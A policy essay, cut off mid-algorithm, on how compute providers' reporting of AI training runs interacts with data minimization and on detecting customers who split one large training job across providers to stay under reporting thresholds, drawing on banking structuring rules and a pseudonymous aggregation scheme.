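# Whether data minimization defeats the detection of evasion in compute oversight

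## What cloud providers report about AI training, and what data minimization asks

Compute oversight is governments' effort to find out who trains the most powerful AI models by tracking the computing hardware that training requires. It relies mainly on reports from compute providers, companies that rent out computing hardware, usually as a cloud service. When a customer's training job passes a set amount of computation, called the reporting threshold, the provider notifies a government agency. The drafters of such a rule must decide how much the provider has to know about its customers and how much of that it has to report.

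Compute oversight can involve three kinds of data. An identity record includes the customer's name, address, payment details and owners. A usage record shows how much hardware the customer used, of what kind and for how long. Workload content is the customer's code, training data and model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a policy paper on compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, divides the technical work in roughly the same way, into identity verification, compute accounting and workload classification. Workload classification means judging from outside whether a job is training an AI model, running a finished one, or doing something else.

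### Why training runs on rented hardware

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, a little each time. For a large model, this occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Egan and Heim (2023) report in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the computation used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than hardware became cheaper. Building and running their own data centers is therefore impractical for most developers, so they rent computing power.

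AI developers rent from very few cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of a global market worth roughly $180 billion, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Some developers receive part of their funding as credits for cloud computing. This concentration helps regulators, because a handful of firms can describe a large part of the world's AI training. A provider can also cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export. Egan and Heim count this among the main advantages of oversight through the cloud.

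Reporting by cloud providers doesn't cover technology companies that train on their own chips, because these companies have no outside provider to report them. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep the same records about their internal use, but leave the idea for further research.

Their proposal takes its name, know-your-customer, from banking, where the law requires banks to check who their clients are and report suspicious transactions. Cloud companies' existing checks are looser. In 2021 they told the US Commerce Department that they collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though most required an email address and a means of payment. They can also see when a customer uses a great deal of computing capacity, but they know far less about what the customer is computing. Allison and Triolo expected that providers would have to ask customers how they train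 their models and test them for safety, and would largely have to rely on their answers. Encryption further limits what providers can see. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how all three large providers let customers encrypt their data so that the provider cannot read it.

### Counting operations

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Providers do not bill by the operation. They bill by the chip-hour, one chip for one hour, and Egan and Heim favor a threshold in operations partly because chip-hours convert into them:

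operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilization

A chip's utilization is the share of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, and 40 percent is a reasonable estimate for a large training job. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

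At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. A customer with 30,000 of these chips would need a little over three months, and at two dollars per chip-hour the run would cost about $140 million. At a threshold of 10^25, the run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or ten days on the same chips, and cost $14 million. Faster chips shorten the time, so a usage record has to include the kind of hardware as well as the hours.

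The developer can instead estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments), then by six. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

The developer's count is more accurate, because a provider that looks only at its billing data does not know the utilization, which can determine whether a job crossed the threshold. Those 70 million chip-hours allow at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. If the job ran at 30 percent of peak speed, it used 7.5 × 10^25 operations and stayed under the threshold; at 50 percent, it used 1.25 × 10^26 and went over. A job that uses 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many operations in the same time. The provider can therefore give a ceiling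 and an estimate, but a more exact figure requires asking the customer or looking more closely at the work.

The reason to count operations is that more computation has typically produced a more capable model, and a regulator can know the amount before anyone has tested the model. The threshold is a filter that does not affect most customers, not a measure of danger. As developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it once caught, so Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the figure periodically with industry.

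### The American rules

The US effort to require reporting from cloud providers began as a response to hacking. Foreign attackers had been renting American servers, using them for an intrusion and moving on before investigators could identify who they were. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The effort stalled early in the Biden administration amid industry resistance, according to Allison and Triolo.

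President Biden revived it with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a broad order on AI signed on October 30. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government themselves. Section 4.2(c) also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report any foreign person who used their hardware to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the department set its own technical test, a model met that description if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster within a single data center that had fast internal connections and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips.

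The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024. The draft would impose two separate duties, which summaries often treat as one.

The identification duty is broader. Every American provider would have to run a customer identification program and collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would have to verify these details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person or company that ultimately owns or controls a customer; the draft covers individuals who exercise "substantial control" or hold at least a 25 percent stake. American resellers would have the same duties as other providers, and foreign resellers would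 need their own identification program before an American company could do business with them.

The reporting duty applies only to foreign persons who train large models. The draft left the threshold itself to later rules. The report would include, about the customer:

- the legal name, all business names, and the ultimate beneficial owner
- the address, and the locations from which the training request comes
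- payment details, down to credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets
- email and telephone contacts
- internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

and about the training job:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of chip
- security practices for the trained model, and any serious breaches in the past four years

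The list does not include code, training data or the model itself. The draft covers identity in more detail than usage, requiring one estimate of the job's size and no running record of chip-hours. But the Bureau of Industry and Security could demand more information after any report if it saw a national security concern, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

A provider would also have 15 days to file the first report, counted from the transaction or from when it had "knowledge" of one. Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) traces that standard to export control law, where knowledge includes having reason to know and willful avoidance of the facts is no defense. The duty can arise partway through a job. In one of the draft's examples, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, later has reason to believe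 that the model will meet the technical conditions, and must then report it.

Early critics objected, among other things, that skilled attackers would get around any identity check. The rule has not taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as proposed, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert has had it under "processing consultation" since comments closed on April 29, 2024. President Trump revoked one of its two legal bases, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The other, the 2021 order on identity checks, still appears in a later notice among the measures against foreign cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce could presumably finish the identification program under that order, but the training report requirement came from the revoked order and would need a new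 order. The government has meanwhile turned to export law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers serving certain foreign-owned companies.

The 2024 draft never became binding, but it remains the most detailed official account of what a government would want a cloud company to report. That makes it a useful benchmark for designs that collect less or more data.

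### The European threshold

The European Union adopted its AI Act on June 13, 2024. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part), a tenth of the American figure. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must also test the model and keep it secure.

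In the Act, "provider" means the developer, which can mislead readers used to the American debate. The cloud company that rents out the hardware has no duty to report the training. A developer can directly count the operations in its whole training job, including any parts run on other companies' hardware, while a cloud company knows only what ran on its own machines. But the developer is also the one with a reason not to report, and the Commission receives no report from a cloud company that it could use to check the developer's.

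### What data minimization asks

The best-known statement of data minimization is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Data too thin to serve their purpose are not adequate, so the principle does not always favor collecting less. How much data is necessary depends on the purpose. A few fields are enough to learn that a named company has passed 10^26 operations with one provider. Detecting structuring, the splitting of one job into pieces that each stay below the reporting threshold, may require more.

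The GDPR protects living people, and customers who can spend $140 million on one training job are nearly always companies. A company's name and total chip-hours are not personal data, but the regulation does cover some related details, such as an individual owner's name, an employee's telephone number, or a log of when a particular administrator signed in. Commenters raised the GDPR with the Commerce Department in 2021, and the department replied in its 2024 draft that it had tried to stay within such laws, which either did not protect the information or had an exemption that applied. For most of what a compute provider would report, data minimization is a design principle borrowed from privacy law. The principle is to collect, keep and share no more data than a stated purpose needs. Here it mainly serves commercial interests, because a competitor could learn a good deal about a company's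 next product from a training job's start and end dates, chip count and chip model.

As a design principle it involves four choices, which a legislator can make separately.

Most attention goes to the choice of which data to collect. The 2024 draft left out national identification numbers, which the department considered burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity. American banks, by contrast, must obtain an identification number from every customer.

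A reporting scheme also has to set how long providers keep the data. The draft would have them hold identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, while banks keep theirs for five. The GDPR treats storage time as a distinct principle from data minimization, but the two are hard to separate when designing a reporting scheme, because a deleted record is as useless to an investigator as one that was never made.

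A rule must also specify who can see the data. Under the draft, only provider staff and outside parties with a need to know could open the identity records, though providers could still share information about threats with one another and with the government. Providers would have to send the full training report to the Commerce Department. A different rule might leave the identity record with the provider and let the agency request it only when a usage record gave it a reason to.

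The last consideration is the form in which data are reported. A provider can report a name or a code that stands for it, an exact figure or a range, and each job separately or a monthly total. The 2024 draft was inconsistent on this point. It defined "disassociability" as the processing of data without tying them to individuals or devices beyond what a system needs to operate, and it included a question about whether companies had privacy-protecting ways to verify identity, but its reporting fields called for actual names and card numbers.

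Because the four choices are separate, "collecting little" can describe quite different rules. One rule might have a provider gather extensive records, keep them for years and pass on almost nothing, while another might have it gather five fields and send them all to the government every month.

Critics of data minimization argue that an agency cannot tell that several modest jobs belong to one large one if it receives only a few fields, from each provider separately and for a limited time. As a result, they say, it misses the customers it most needs to find. Defenders answer that a few well-chosen fields are enough to add the jobs together, and that collecting much more would expose honest customers without stopping a well-funded evader from hiding behind front companies and false papers.

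## How collecting little can hide a split training job

### Structuring in banking

When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash at an American bank, the bank must file a currency transaction report with the Treasury. A customer could avoid the report by bringing the money in smaller amounts, so the regulation also requires banks to add. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the government's online text of the rule, several cash transactions count as one if they total more than $10,000 in a business day and the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person". All of a bank's domestic branches count as a single bank. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for federal bank examiners, makes management responsible for having systems that do this adding throughout the bank. (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the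 law behind the report.)

A bank has to add together only the deposits a person makes at that bank in one business day. Suppose someone with $12,000 in cash makes two deposits of $2,000 at each of three banks. Each bank counts a total of $4,000 and has nothing to file.

Splitting money to avoid the report is legally known as structuring, and it is illegal in itself. FFIEC's *Appendix G* defines it to include cash transactions of any size, at any number of banks and over any number of days, if the purpose is to evade the report. The depositor with $12,000 has broken the law if that was the aim, even though all three banks followed the adding rule. eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* also bans assisting in structuring and causing a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement.

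The size of a customer's deposits rarely proves why the customer made them. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, FFIEC warns examiners and banks against assuming that structuring has occurred. The bank should look at the account's history and what else it knows about the customer. If it still has reason to suspect evasion, and at least $5,000 is involved, it files a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, explains that banks do not add up deposits from different days for the currency report, but that such deposits can still be structuring and banks must have systems that look for it. Those systems depend on the bank's records of transactions that were too small to report.

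Structuring is among the suspected crimes that banks report most often, according to FFIEC, so banks evidently notice a good deal of it. The reports cannot show what share they notice, because banks do not report the split transactions they miss.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a compute provider can detect a training job split across its own data centers relatively easily, because it can see all of its hardware and all of the customer's use of it. When the customer splits the job across several providers, no single provider can see the whole job, much as a bank usually can't see a customer's accounts at other banks.

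### Which records a customer can falsify

Adding up the pieces of a split training job requires knowing each piece's size and owner. The usage record gives the size and the identity record gives the owner, but the two records are not equally trustworthy. *Governing Through the Cloud* includes a table of the data that providers hold, with a judgment on how easily a customer could get around each kind.

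Providers already collect the information in an identity record, but a customer can fake much of it. The paper notes that in 2024 websites were already offering AI-generated photographs of plausible fake identity documents, and that the same methods could produce fake business documents.

The usage record is much harder to corrupt because it comes from the provider's own metering, not from the customer. The paper rates billing data as "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter.

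Providers typically cannot keep or inspect workload content, because they have designed their services that way. Technical measurements, such as power consumption and traffic between machines, fall between usage data and content. A customer can disguise some of these measurements by changing how the job runs, though this would probably reduce its performance.

The paper bases these ratings on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies, and did not test them by trying to deceive a provider. That hardly matters for billing data, because it is clear why those data are reliable. For identity data, how hard a record is to fake surely depends on how carefully the provider checks it. Few customers train at this scale, and the paper suggests that providers could afford to investigate each one thoroughly, as banks do with high-risk clients.

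To detect structuring, an agency has to group usage records by customer before adding them up. It can trust the amounts, but the grouping depends on identity, which a determined customer can falsify.

### One job in six pieces

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the reporting threshold is 10^26. On H100 chips at 40 percent utilization, the job needs about 83 million chip-hours and costs $167 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developer divides it into six pieces of 2 × 10^25 operations and buys two pieces from each of three providers. The pieces run one after another on 30,000 chips. Each piece takes about 19 days and costs $28 million, and the whole job takes a little under four months.

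The job is split in the same proportions as the $12,000 in the three-bank example. Each piece is 20 percent of the threshold, and each provider's share is 40 percent.

What the regulator sees depends on the reporting rule and the customer's behavior. Four of the five cases below have a reporting floor of 10^24 operations, a lower threshold above which providers already pass on usage records. Some use a persistent pseudonym, a code that stands for the same customer in every report without naming them.

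| Case | What reaches the regulator | Largest total it can assign to one customer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Providers report only jobs that cross the threshold | Nothing | None |
| (b) Floor of 10^24, with the same pseudonym at every provider | Six records under one code | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| (c) Floor of 10^24, with a new pseudonym at each provider | Six records under three codes | 4 × 10^25 |
| (d) Floor of 10^24, with full names, but a different front company buys each piece | Six records under six company names | 2 × 10^25 |
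| (e) As in (b), but everyone deletes each record 30 days after the piece ends | Six records under one code, never more than two at a time | 4 × 10^25 |

Only the persistent pseudonym in case (b) reveals a total above the threshold.

In case (a), it makes no difference how much identity data the report form requires. The 2024 American draft would have required providers to report card numbers and the customer's owners, but a provider fills in the form only for a job that qualifies, and no piece of the split job qualifies.

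The floor of 10^24 operations changes this. It is a hundredth of the threshold and corresponds to a job costing about $1.4 million. Each piece is 20 times as large as the floor, so six records reach the regulator. In case (b) the records carry the same code, so the regulator can easily add them up and learn that one customer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, though not who the customer is. It can then ask a provider for the name.

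The records still do not show that there was one job, because a customer who trained six separate models of 2 × 10^25 operations each would leave the same six records. *Governing Through the Cloud* correctly treats a customer's total as an upper bound on the size of any single job. The total justifies questioning the customer, much as two deposits of $9,900 would. The paper suggests having the customer declare what the computing was for, such as several small models instead of one large one, and having the provider check whether the usage fits.

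Case (c) has the same fields and floor as case (b), and the customer is equally honest about its identity. But each provider assigns its own code, so the regulator sees three unrelated customers, each at 40 percent of the threshold.

Case (e) fails because of timing. The pieces end about 19 days apart and each record lasts 30 days, so the record of the first piece is gone by the time a third ends. The American draft would have had providers keep identity records for two years, which would be long enough here if a rule applied the same period to usage records. A regulator could also delete the separate records and keep a running total for each code.

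In case (d), where the rule requires full names and the developer uses front companies, the regulator receives more data than in any other case. Yet the total it can assign to any one customer is smaller than in every case except the one in which it receives nothing. The comparison with case (b) is a little unfair because the customer's behavior changed along with the rule. If the developer had bought all six pieces in its own name, a rule requiring full names would have revealed the total just as a pseudonym did. If it had used six front companies under the pseudonym rule, the regulator would have seen six codes at 2 × 10^25 each. A name is therefore no more useful than a good pseudonym for adding up a customer's purchases, whether or not the customer is honest about its identity.

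### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that data minimization defeats detection has four premises:

1. Each piece looks ordinary on its own.
2. Only linkage reveals the sum. (Linkage means establishing that two records belong to the same customer or the same job.)
3. Linkage requires records of use below the threshold and an identifier that those records share.
4. Data minimization removes the records or the identifier.

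If all four hold, a regulator that collects little cannot detect a split job.

The pieces don't look ordinary to the provider, because a customer who spends $28 million in 19 days is a major account. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department from the two researchers behind the know-your-customer proposal, note that renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider. Staff at all three companies would probably know this customer. The pieces are ordinary only in that nobody has to report them, and that depends on where the threshold is set. Each piece in the example is twice the European threshold of 10^25.

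*Governing Through the Cloud* makes a stronger objection to this premise. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times the computation of the last one. If the threshold is just above existing models, a developer who wants to train the next generation unnoticed needs more than ten providers with large enough clusters, and few such providers exist. This seems right for a job of 10^27 operations, but a job of 1.2 × 10^26 could be split between just two providers and stay under the threshold at each. The objection also depends on each provider recognizing its own customer, and a developer using front companies can appear to one provider as several customers.

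Linking the providers' records is the only way to get the total, but there are other signs of a large job. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, to catch customers who do part of a job with one provider and then move on. In the example, 30,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a rate that would reach the threshold in 96 days. Any of the three providers could see this on the first day from its own usage record. The rate can't replace the total, however, because it would also flag customers who rent a big cluster for a short, innocent job, and it would work less well on a job that ran more slowly on fewer chips.

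If a powerful new model appears and nobody has reported training it, a regulator can ask compute providers which customers used enough hardware to train it. The paper compares this to a selective tax audit. This approach requires no routine reporting below the threshold, but the providers must have kept their records.

The third premise is sound but incomplete. Linking the records does require that they exist and share an identifier, though the identifier doesn't have to be a name. The records must also exist at the same time, unless someone has kept a running total, and some person or system must be able to compare records from all three providers.

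**Does minimization remove what linkage requires?** Here it matters which of the four choices in data minimization a legislator has used:

- *Which data to collect.* If nobody reports or records usage below the threshold, there is nothing to link, as in case (a).
- *How long to keep the data.* Early deletion means that the records never exist together, as in case (e).
- *Who can see the data.* If each provider keeps its records to itself, nobody can compare them. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding entries that two lists share, might get around this.
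- *The form of the data.* A code that changes from one provider to the next removes the common identifier, as in case (c).

Any one of these choices can be enough to hide the job, and a legislator could make it without thinking about structuring. For example, deleting records after 30 days sounds like good practice.

However, the fourth premise is false as a claim about data minimization in general. The rule in case (b) is minimized by any reasonable standard. The regulator gets no names, addresses, payment details or workload content, and no records of jobs under 10^24 operations. It gets only a code, a quantity and a date, which are enough to detect structuring. If a rule is meant partly to detect structuring, data minimization would call for exactly these fields, since it requires data adequate for the purpose. On that view, cases (a), (c) and (e) misapply the principle.

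The argument that minimization defeats detection also overreaches because it suggests that detection would have succeeded without minimization. In case (d), the regulator has full names for every job above the floor but still cannot add up the pieces because of the front companies.

Banking has the same difficulty despite its much heavier identity checks. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) instructs banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, so a bank should not automatically add their cash together even when it knows the same person owns them. Evidence can overcome this presumption, for instance if the businesses share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In the guidance's example, two companies that regularly mix their funds deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day,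 and the bank must report $11,000.

This guidance also offers the best argument for collecting more data, because the evidence that exposed the two companies came from identity and payment records. A regulator with six full identity records might find that two of the companies share a director or a bank account, which six pseudonyms would not reveal. Names alone do not add up the pieces of a split training job, but they can prompt an investigation. Its progress depends on how carelessly the customer set up its front companies and how well anyone can establish who owns them.

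The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one stated, but still an important one. Some forms of data minimization hide the total compute of a customer who splits a job under its own identity. Such customers include developers who use three cloud companies for ordinary commercial reasons and don't know their total is over the threshold, and evaders who would split a job but would not risk false papers. Nobody knows how many developers are in either group. A well-funded customer able to use front companies, resellers or false papers would escape under all five rules.

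### Monitoring use below the threshold

In a December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations for identity checks and also wanted the department to monitor activity below it. A reporting floor is one way to do that. Heim was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but the comment gives his and Egan's own views.

Their main proposal was for providers to report, every six months, how much computation they had contracted to customers in each region. A marked rise in below-threshold use by customers in China, for example, might mean that developers there were splitting training jobs to stay below the threshold, or that they were sending small tasks abroad to free their own chips for training. Providers already have these figures, so the burden would be small.

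These totals contain no customer data, which makes this the most private form of monitoring on offer, but also an imprecise one. If customers in a region use 10^27 operations in six months, the job in the example accounts for 12 percent of the total and might stand out. If they use 10^28, it accounts for about 1 percent and could not be distinguished from ordinary changes in demand. Even a clear rise would not show who was responsible or whether it came from one job or fifty. The department could tighten controls on the whole region, as Heim and Egan had in mind, but it could not question a particular developer.

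They also recommended that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold, which comes closer to linkage. They suggested using private set intersection, so that a provider would learn only whether a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere. Inside each company, warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would keep staff aware of customers whose use was growing.

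The six-piece job would not trigger those warnings, since each provider's share is 40 percent of the threshold. A 50 percent warning catches a job of 1.2 × 10^26 operations divided equally between two providers, but misses the same job divided among three. If "approaching the threshold" means anything like 50 percent, the sharing would never begin. A floor has to be far below the threshold to be very useful. If the floor were 10^24 operations and each provider added up the customer's use, the customer would need more than 120 providers to stay below it, and far fewer providers than that have suitable clusters.

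A low threshold puts more honest customers in the regulator's files. Heim and Egan were wary of this, and favored a high threshold partly because it would affect very few companies. They cited an estimate that know-your-customer compliance cost financial firms in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. But their concern was mostly about identity checks. A usage record under a pseudonym is cheaper to produce because the provider already has the numbers for its bills, although somebody still has to make sure each customer gets the same code everywhere.

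*Governing Through the Cloud*, which both also co-wrote, is less consistent on this point. It says that data on use below the threshold could help identify customers who break up their jobs, and it calls for standard reporting across providers. But to protect privacy, it also suggests that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In the six-piece example, no single provider would have such grounds unless the customer's rate of use had already raised suspicion. Reporting on suspicion works only if providers can first compare their records in some other way.

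Any such comparison raises a competition law problem, because providers are rivals and a list of large customers is valuable. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what antitrust law lets cloud companies tell each other. They later suggested in a comment that one-way reporting from the companies to the government would reduce the difficulty. The floor in case (b) is one such arrangement.

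In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as check cashers, in 30 ZIP codes of California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025), a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against the measure, and the replacement order raised the reporting floor to $1,000. The latest version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), took effect on September 3, 2026. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 at certain businesses along the southwest border, which must also verify the identity of the person at the counter.

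The $1,000 floor is a tenth of the usual threshold for cash, while 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the usual threshold for compute. But ordinary people often handle $200 in cash, and hardly anyone would unintentionally spend $1.4 million on a training job. Whether a floor survives probably depends more on how many people it affects than on its ratio to the usual threshold. Banking is generally moving toward fewer reports. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) covers Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans to raise the thresholds for both currency and suspicious activity reports, possibly taking into account how long a bank has known the customer. A government moving in that direction may not be eager to create a new low floor for cloud companies, even if it would affect few customers.

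### What the US Constitution allows a regulator to collect

An American rule would also have to survive in court. In a student article for a Harvard law journal, Lu concludes that the limits the Fourth and First Amendments would place on compute monitoring depend mainly on the kind of record.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it does not protect information that a person has voluntarily given to someone else. In the leading case, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court distinguished the content of a telephone call from the number dialed. The caller gives the number to the telephone company, which records it for its own business reasons, so obtaining it from the company is not a search under the amendment. Lower courts have since treated IP addresses and the address lines of emails the same way. By analogy, Lu expects that the amendment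 would not protect records of how much computing a customer bought and used.

Workload content would probably be protected. Customers who encrypt their training data have deliberately kept it private, which Lu compares to locking a briefcase. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to treat mobile phone location data as something phone owners had freely handed over. Courts disagree, however, about whether customers give up that protection when they accept a cloud company's terms of service. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court held that a Microsoft OneDrive user had done so, while in *United States v. Warshak* an appeals court held that an internet provider's terms did not remove the privacy of its customers' emails. None of these cases involved AI training data, so this conclusion is a prediction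 from related cases.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company may search its customers' files for its own reasons. If a law compels the search, though, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. Lu thinks the 2024 American draft would have avoided this because it required providers to report what they knew, but not to go looking. A rule requiring providers to inspect training data would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge, since they do not do this now and could hardly call it ordinary business.

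The First Amendment applies because a compulsory report is compelled speech. Courts usually let the government require businesses to make disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a statement of when a training run took place and how much computing it used meets that test. A judgment about whether the model could help with malicious activity may not meet it, because the judgment is partly opinion. The American draft depended on such a judgment, since it covered only models with potentially malicious capabilities. A requirement that a provider write software to break its own encryption would face the strictest review, and Lu expects it to fail.

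Lu mentions that providers could cite structuring as an objection to any reporting duty, arguing that the worst customers will avoid it. This objection is weaker against a duty to report plain facts than against compulsory decryption. Courts would likely defer to the government on the reporting duty, for which it has to show only a reasonable connection between the rule and its aim. For compulsory decryption, the government would have to show that the measure was narrowly tailored. Workarounds would count heavily against this more intrusive rule, so the government would need better evidence that it works.

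The floor with persistent pseudonyms is therefore on safe legal ground, because it uses only objective records that providers already have. But pseudonyms have no constitutional advantage over names. Lu places names, IP addresses and payment details in the same safe category as usage figures, so the Constitution would allow Congress to require full identity records for every job above the floor, and whether to do so is a policy question.

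Lu recommends limiting reports to transactional data and objective measures of use, but accepts that "the less information regulators receive, the less useful compute governance" may be. This is doubtful as a general rule. The regulator in case (b) receives fewer fields than the one in case (d) and learns more, and the regulator in case (c) receives the same fields and learns less. The claim is more convincing when applied to workload content. The code and the model files might show whether six pieces trained one model or six, which a usage record cannot. They might even link pieces bought by different front companies, if one piece visibly continued the training from another. This is the strongest reason for wanting access to content, but providers cannot read these records, and they are the ones courts are most likely to protect.

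## Adding up usage records under pseudonyms

A regulator that receives a customer code, a quantity and a date for each large job can total a customer's use across providers, as long as every provider uses the same code for that customer. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure, and is the main argument that limited data are enough to catch structuring. Tim Fist, of the think tank Institute for Progress, also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the procedure relies on that paper's account of what providers can measure.

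Seferis and Fist consider three forms of evasion. A developer can run the pieces of a job one after another, as in the six-piece example, or at the same time under different accounts, with the pieces exchanging updates. It can also disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist think running the pieces one after another is the most practical, because it hardly changes the technical work.

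### What the scheme assumes

The scheme rests on five assumptions, some much safer than others.

Fewer than ten cloud companies can train a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time. Seferis and Fist don't think the exact number matters. A small group can agree on a common report more easily, but adding up the records would work just as well with thirty companies.

Providers can record what the scheme needs without reading a customer's code or data. They already keep usage records for billing, and they log the bandwidth between machines and how much data enters and leaves a cluster to monitor their equipment. Some also record how busy each chip is. This is the safest of the five assumptions because it mostly describes existing practice.

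Providers know who their customers are. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to collect names, billing addresses, card details and similar information. That overstates the requirements in the United States, where the 2024 draft rule never took effect.

Providers could report large jobs to each other or to a central body, identifying customers by code instead of legal name. Seferis and Fist consider this technically easy but politically difficult, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on an international body and a standard procedure. Providers might begin exchanging information voluntarily before such an agreement.

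A developer training in secret wants to finish within about 18 months, and a typical frontier run takes about 100 days. The scheme aims to delay secret training rather than prevent it, stretching it to three years or more, by which time other developers would have moved well ahead. Seferis and Fist call this "effectively safe". It suits a regulator concerned with the newest models, but a three-year delay would be less reassuring to one worried about a particular capability, such as help with building a weapon.

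### Sorting the jobs

The first algorithm decides which jobs might be AI training. Workload classification is a difficult problem in general, but this scheme needs only a rough version of it, and Seferis and Fist would rather investigate an innocent job than miss a training run. For each job, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It retrieves the customer's identifier and the customer's own statement of what the job is for. If the customer declares training, the job gets the label "training" and the sorting ends there.
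2. Otherwise it takes three figures from the provider's records: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines.
3. It compares each figure with a limit. A job that reaches all three limits is "training", a job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and a job that reaches none is "non-training".

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, the same as the reporting floor in the six-piece example. The limit has to be this low because the next algorithm can only add up pieces that the first one has kept.

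They give no figure for operations per second, but they explain how to choose one. The limit should be low enough that a developer who stays under it needs three to four years to train a frontier model. For a job of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, that gives

10^26 operations ÷ 9.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

or about 2,600 H100 chips at 40 percent utilization. A four-year period would lower the limit to about 2,000 chips.

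The bandwidth limit should be close to the speed of the best connections between chips. Ordinary training needs very fast links because the machines exchange updates after every step, but a customer who rents thousands of machines to serve web pages doesn't need them.

Seferis and Fist argue that customers cannot defeat this sorting by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove real activity. This is right about total operations, which the model's size and training data largely determine. It is less convincing for the rate and bandwidth figures, because a developer can lower the rate by taking longer, and newer training methods need much less bandwidth. This matters little here, because a job counts as potential training if it reaches any one limit.

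### Adding up one customer's jobs

The second algorithm takes a single customer's jobs, leaves out those labeled "non-training", and looks for combinations large enough to be one frontier run:

1. For every set of jobs that ran one after another, it adds up the operations and divides the sum by the combined running time. If the total reaches the reporting threshold, or the rate reaches the rate limit, the customer gets the label "to-be-inspected".
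2. It does the same for every set of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data with each other.
3. It repeats the tests on mixed sets, in which some jobs ran in sequence and others in parallel.

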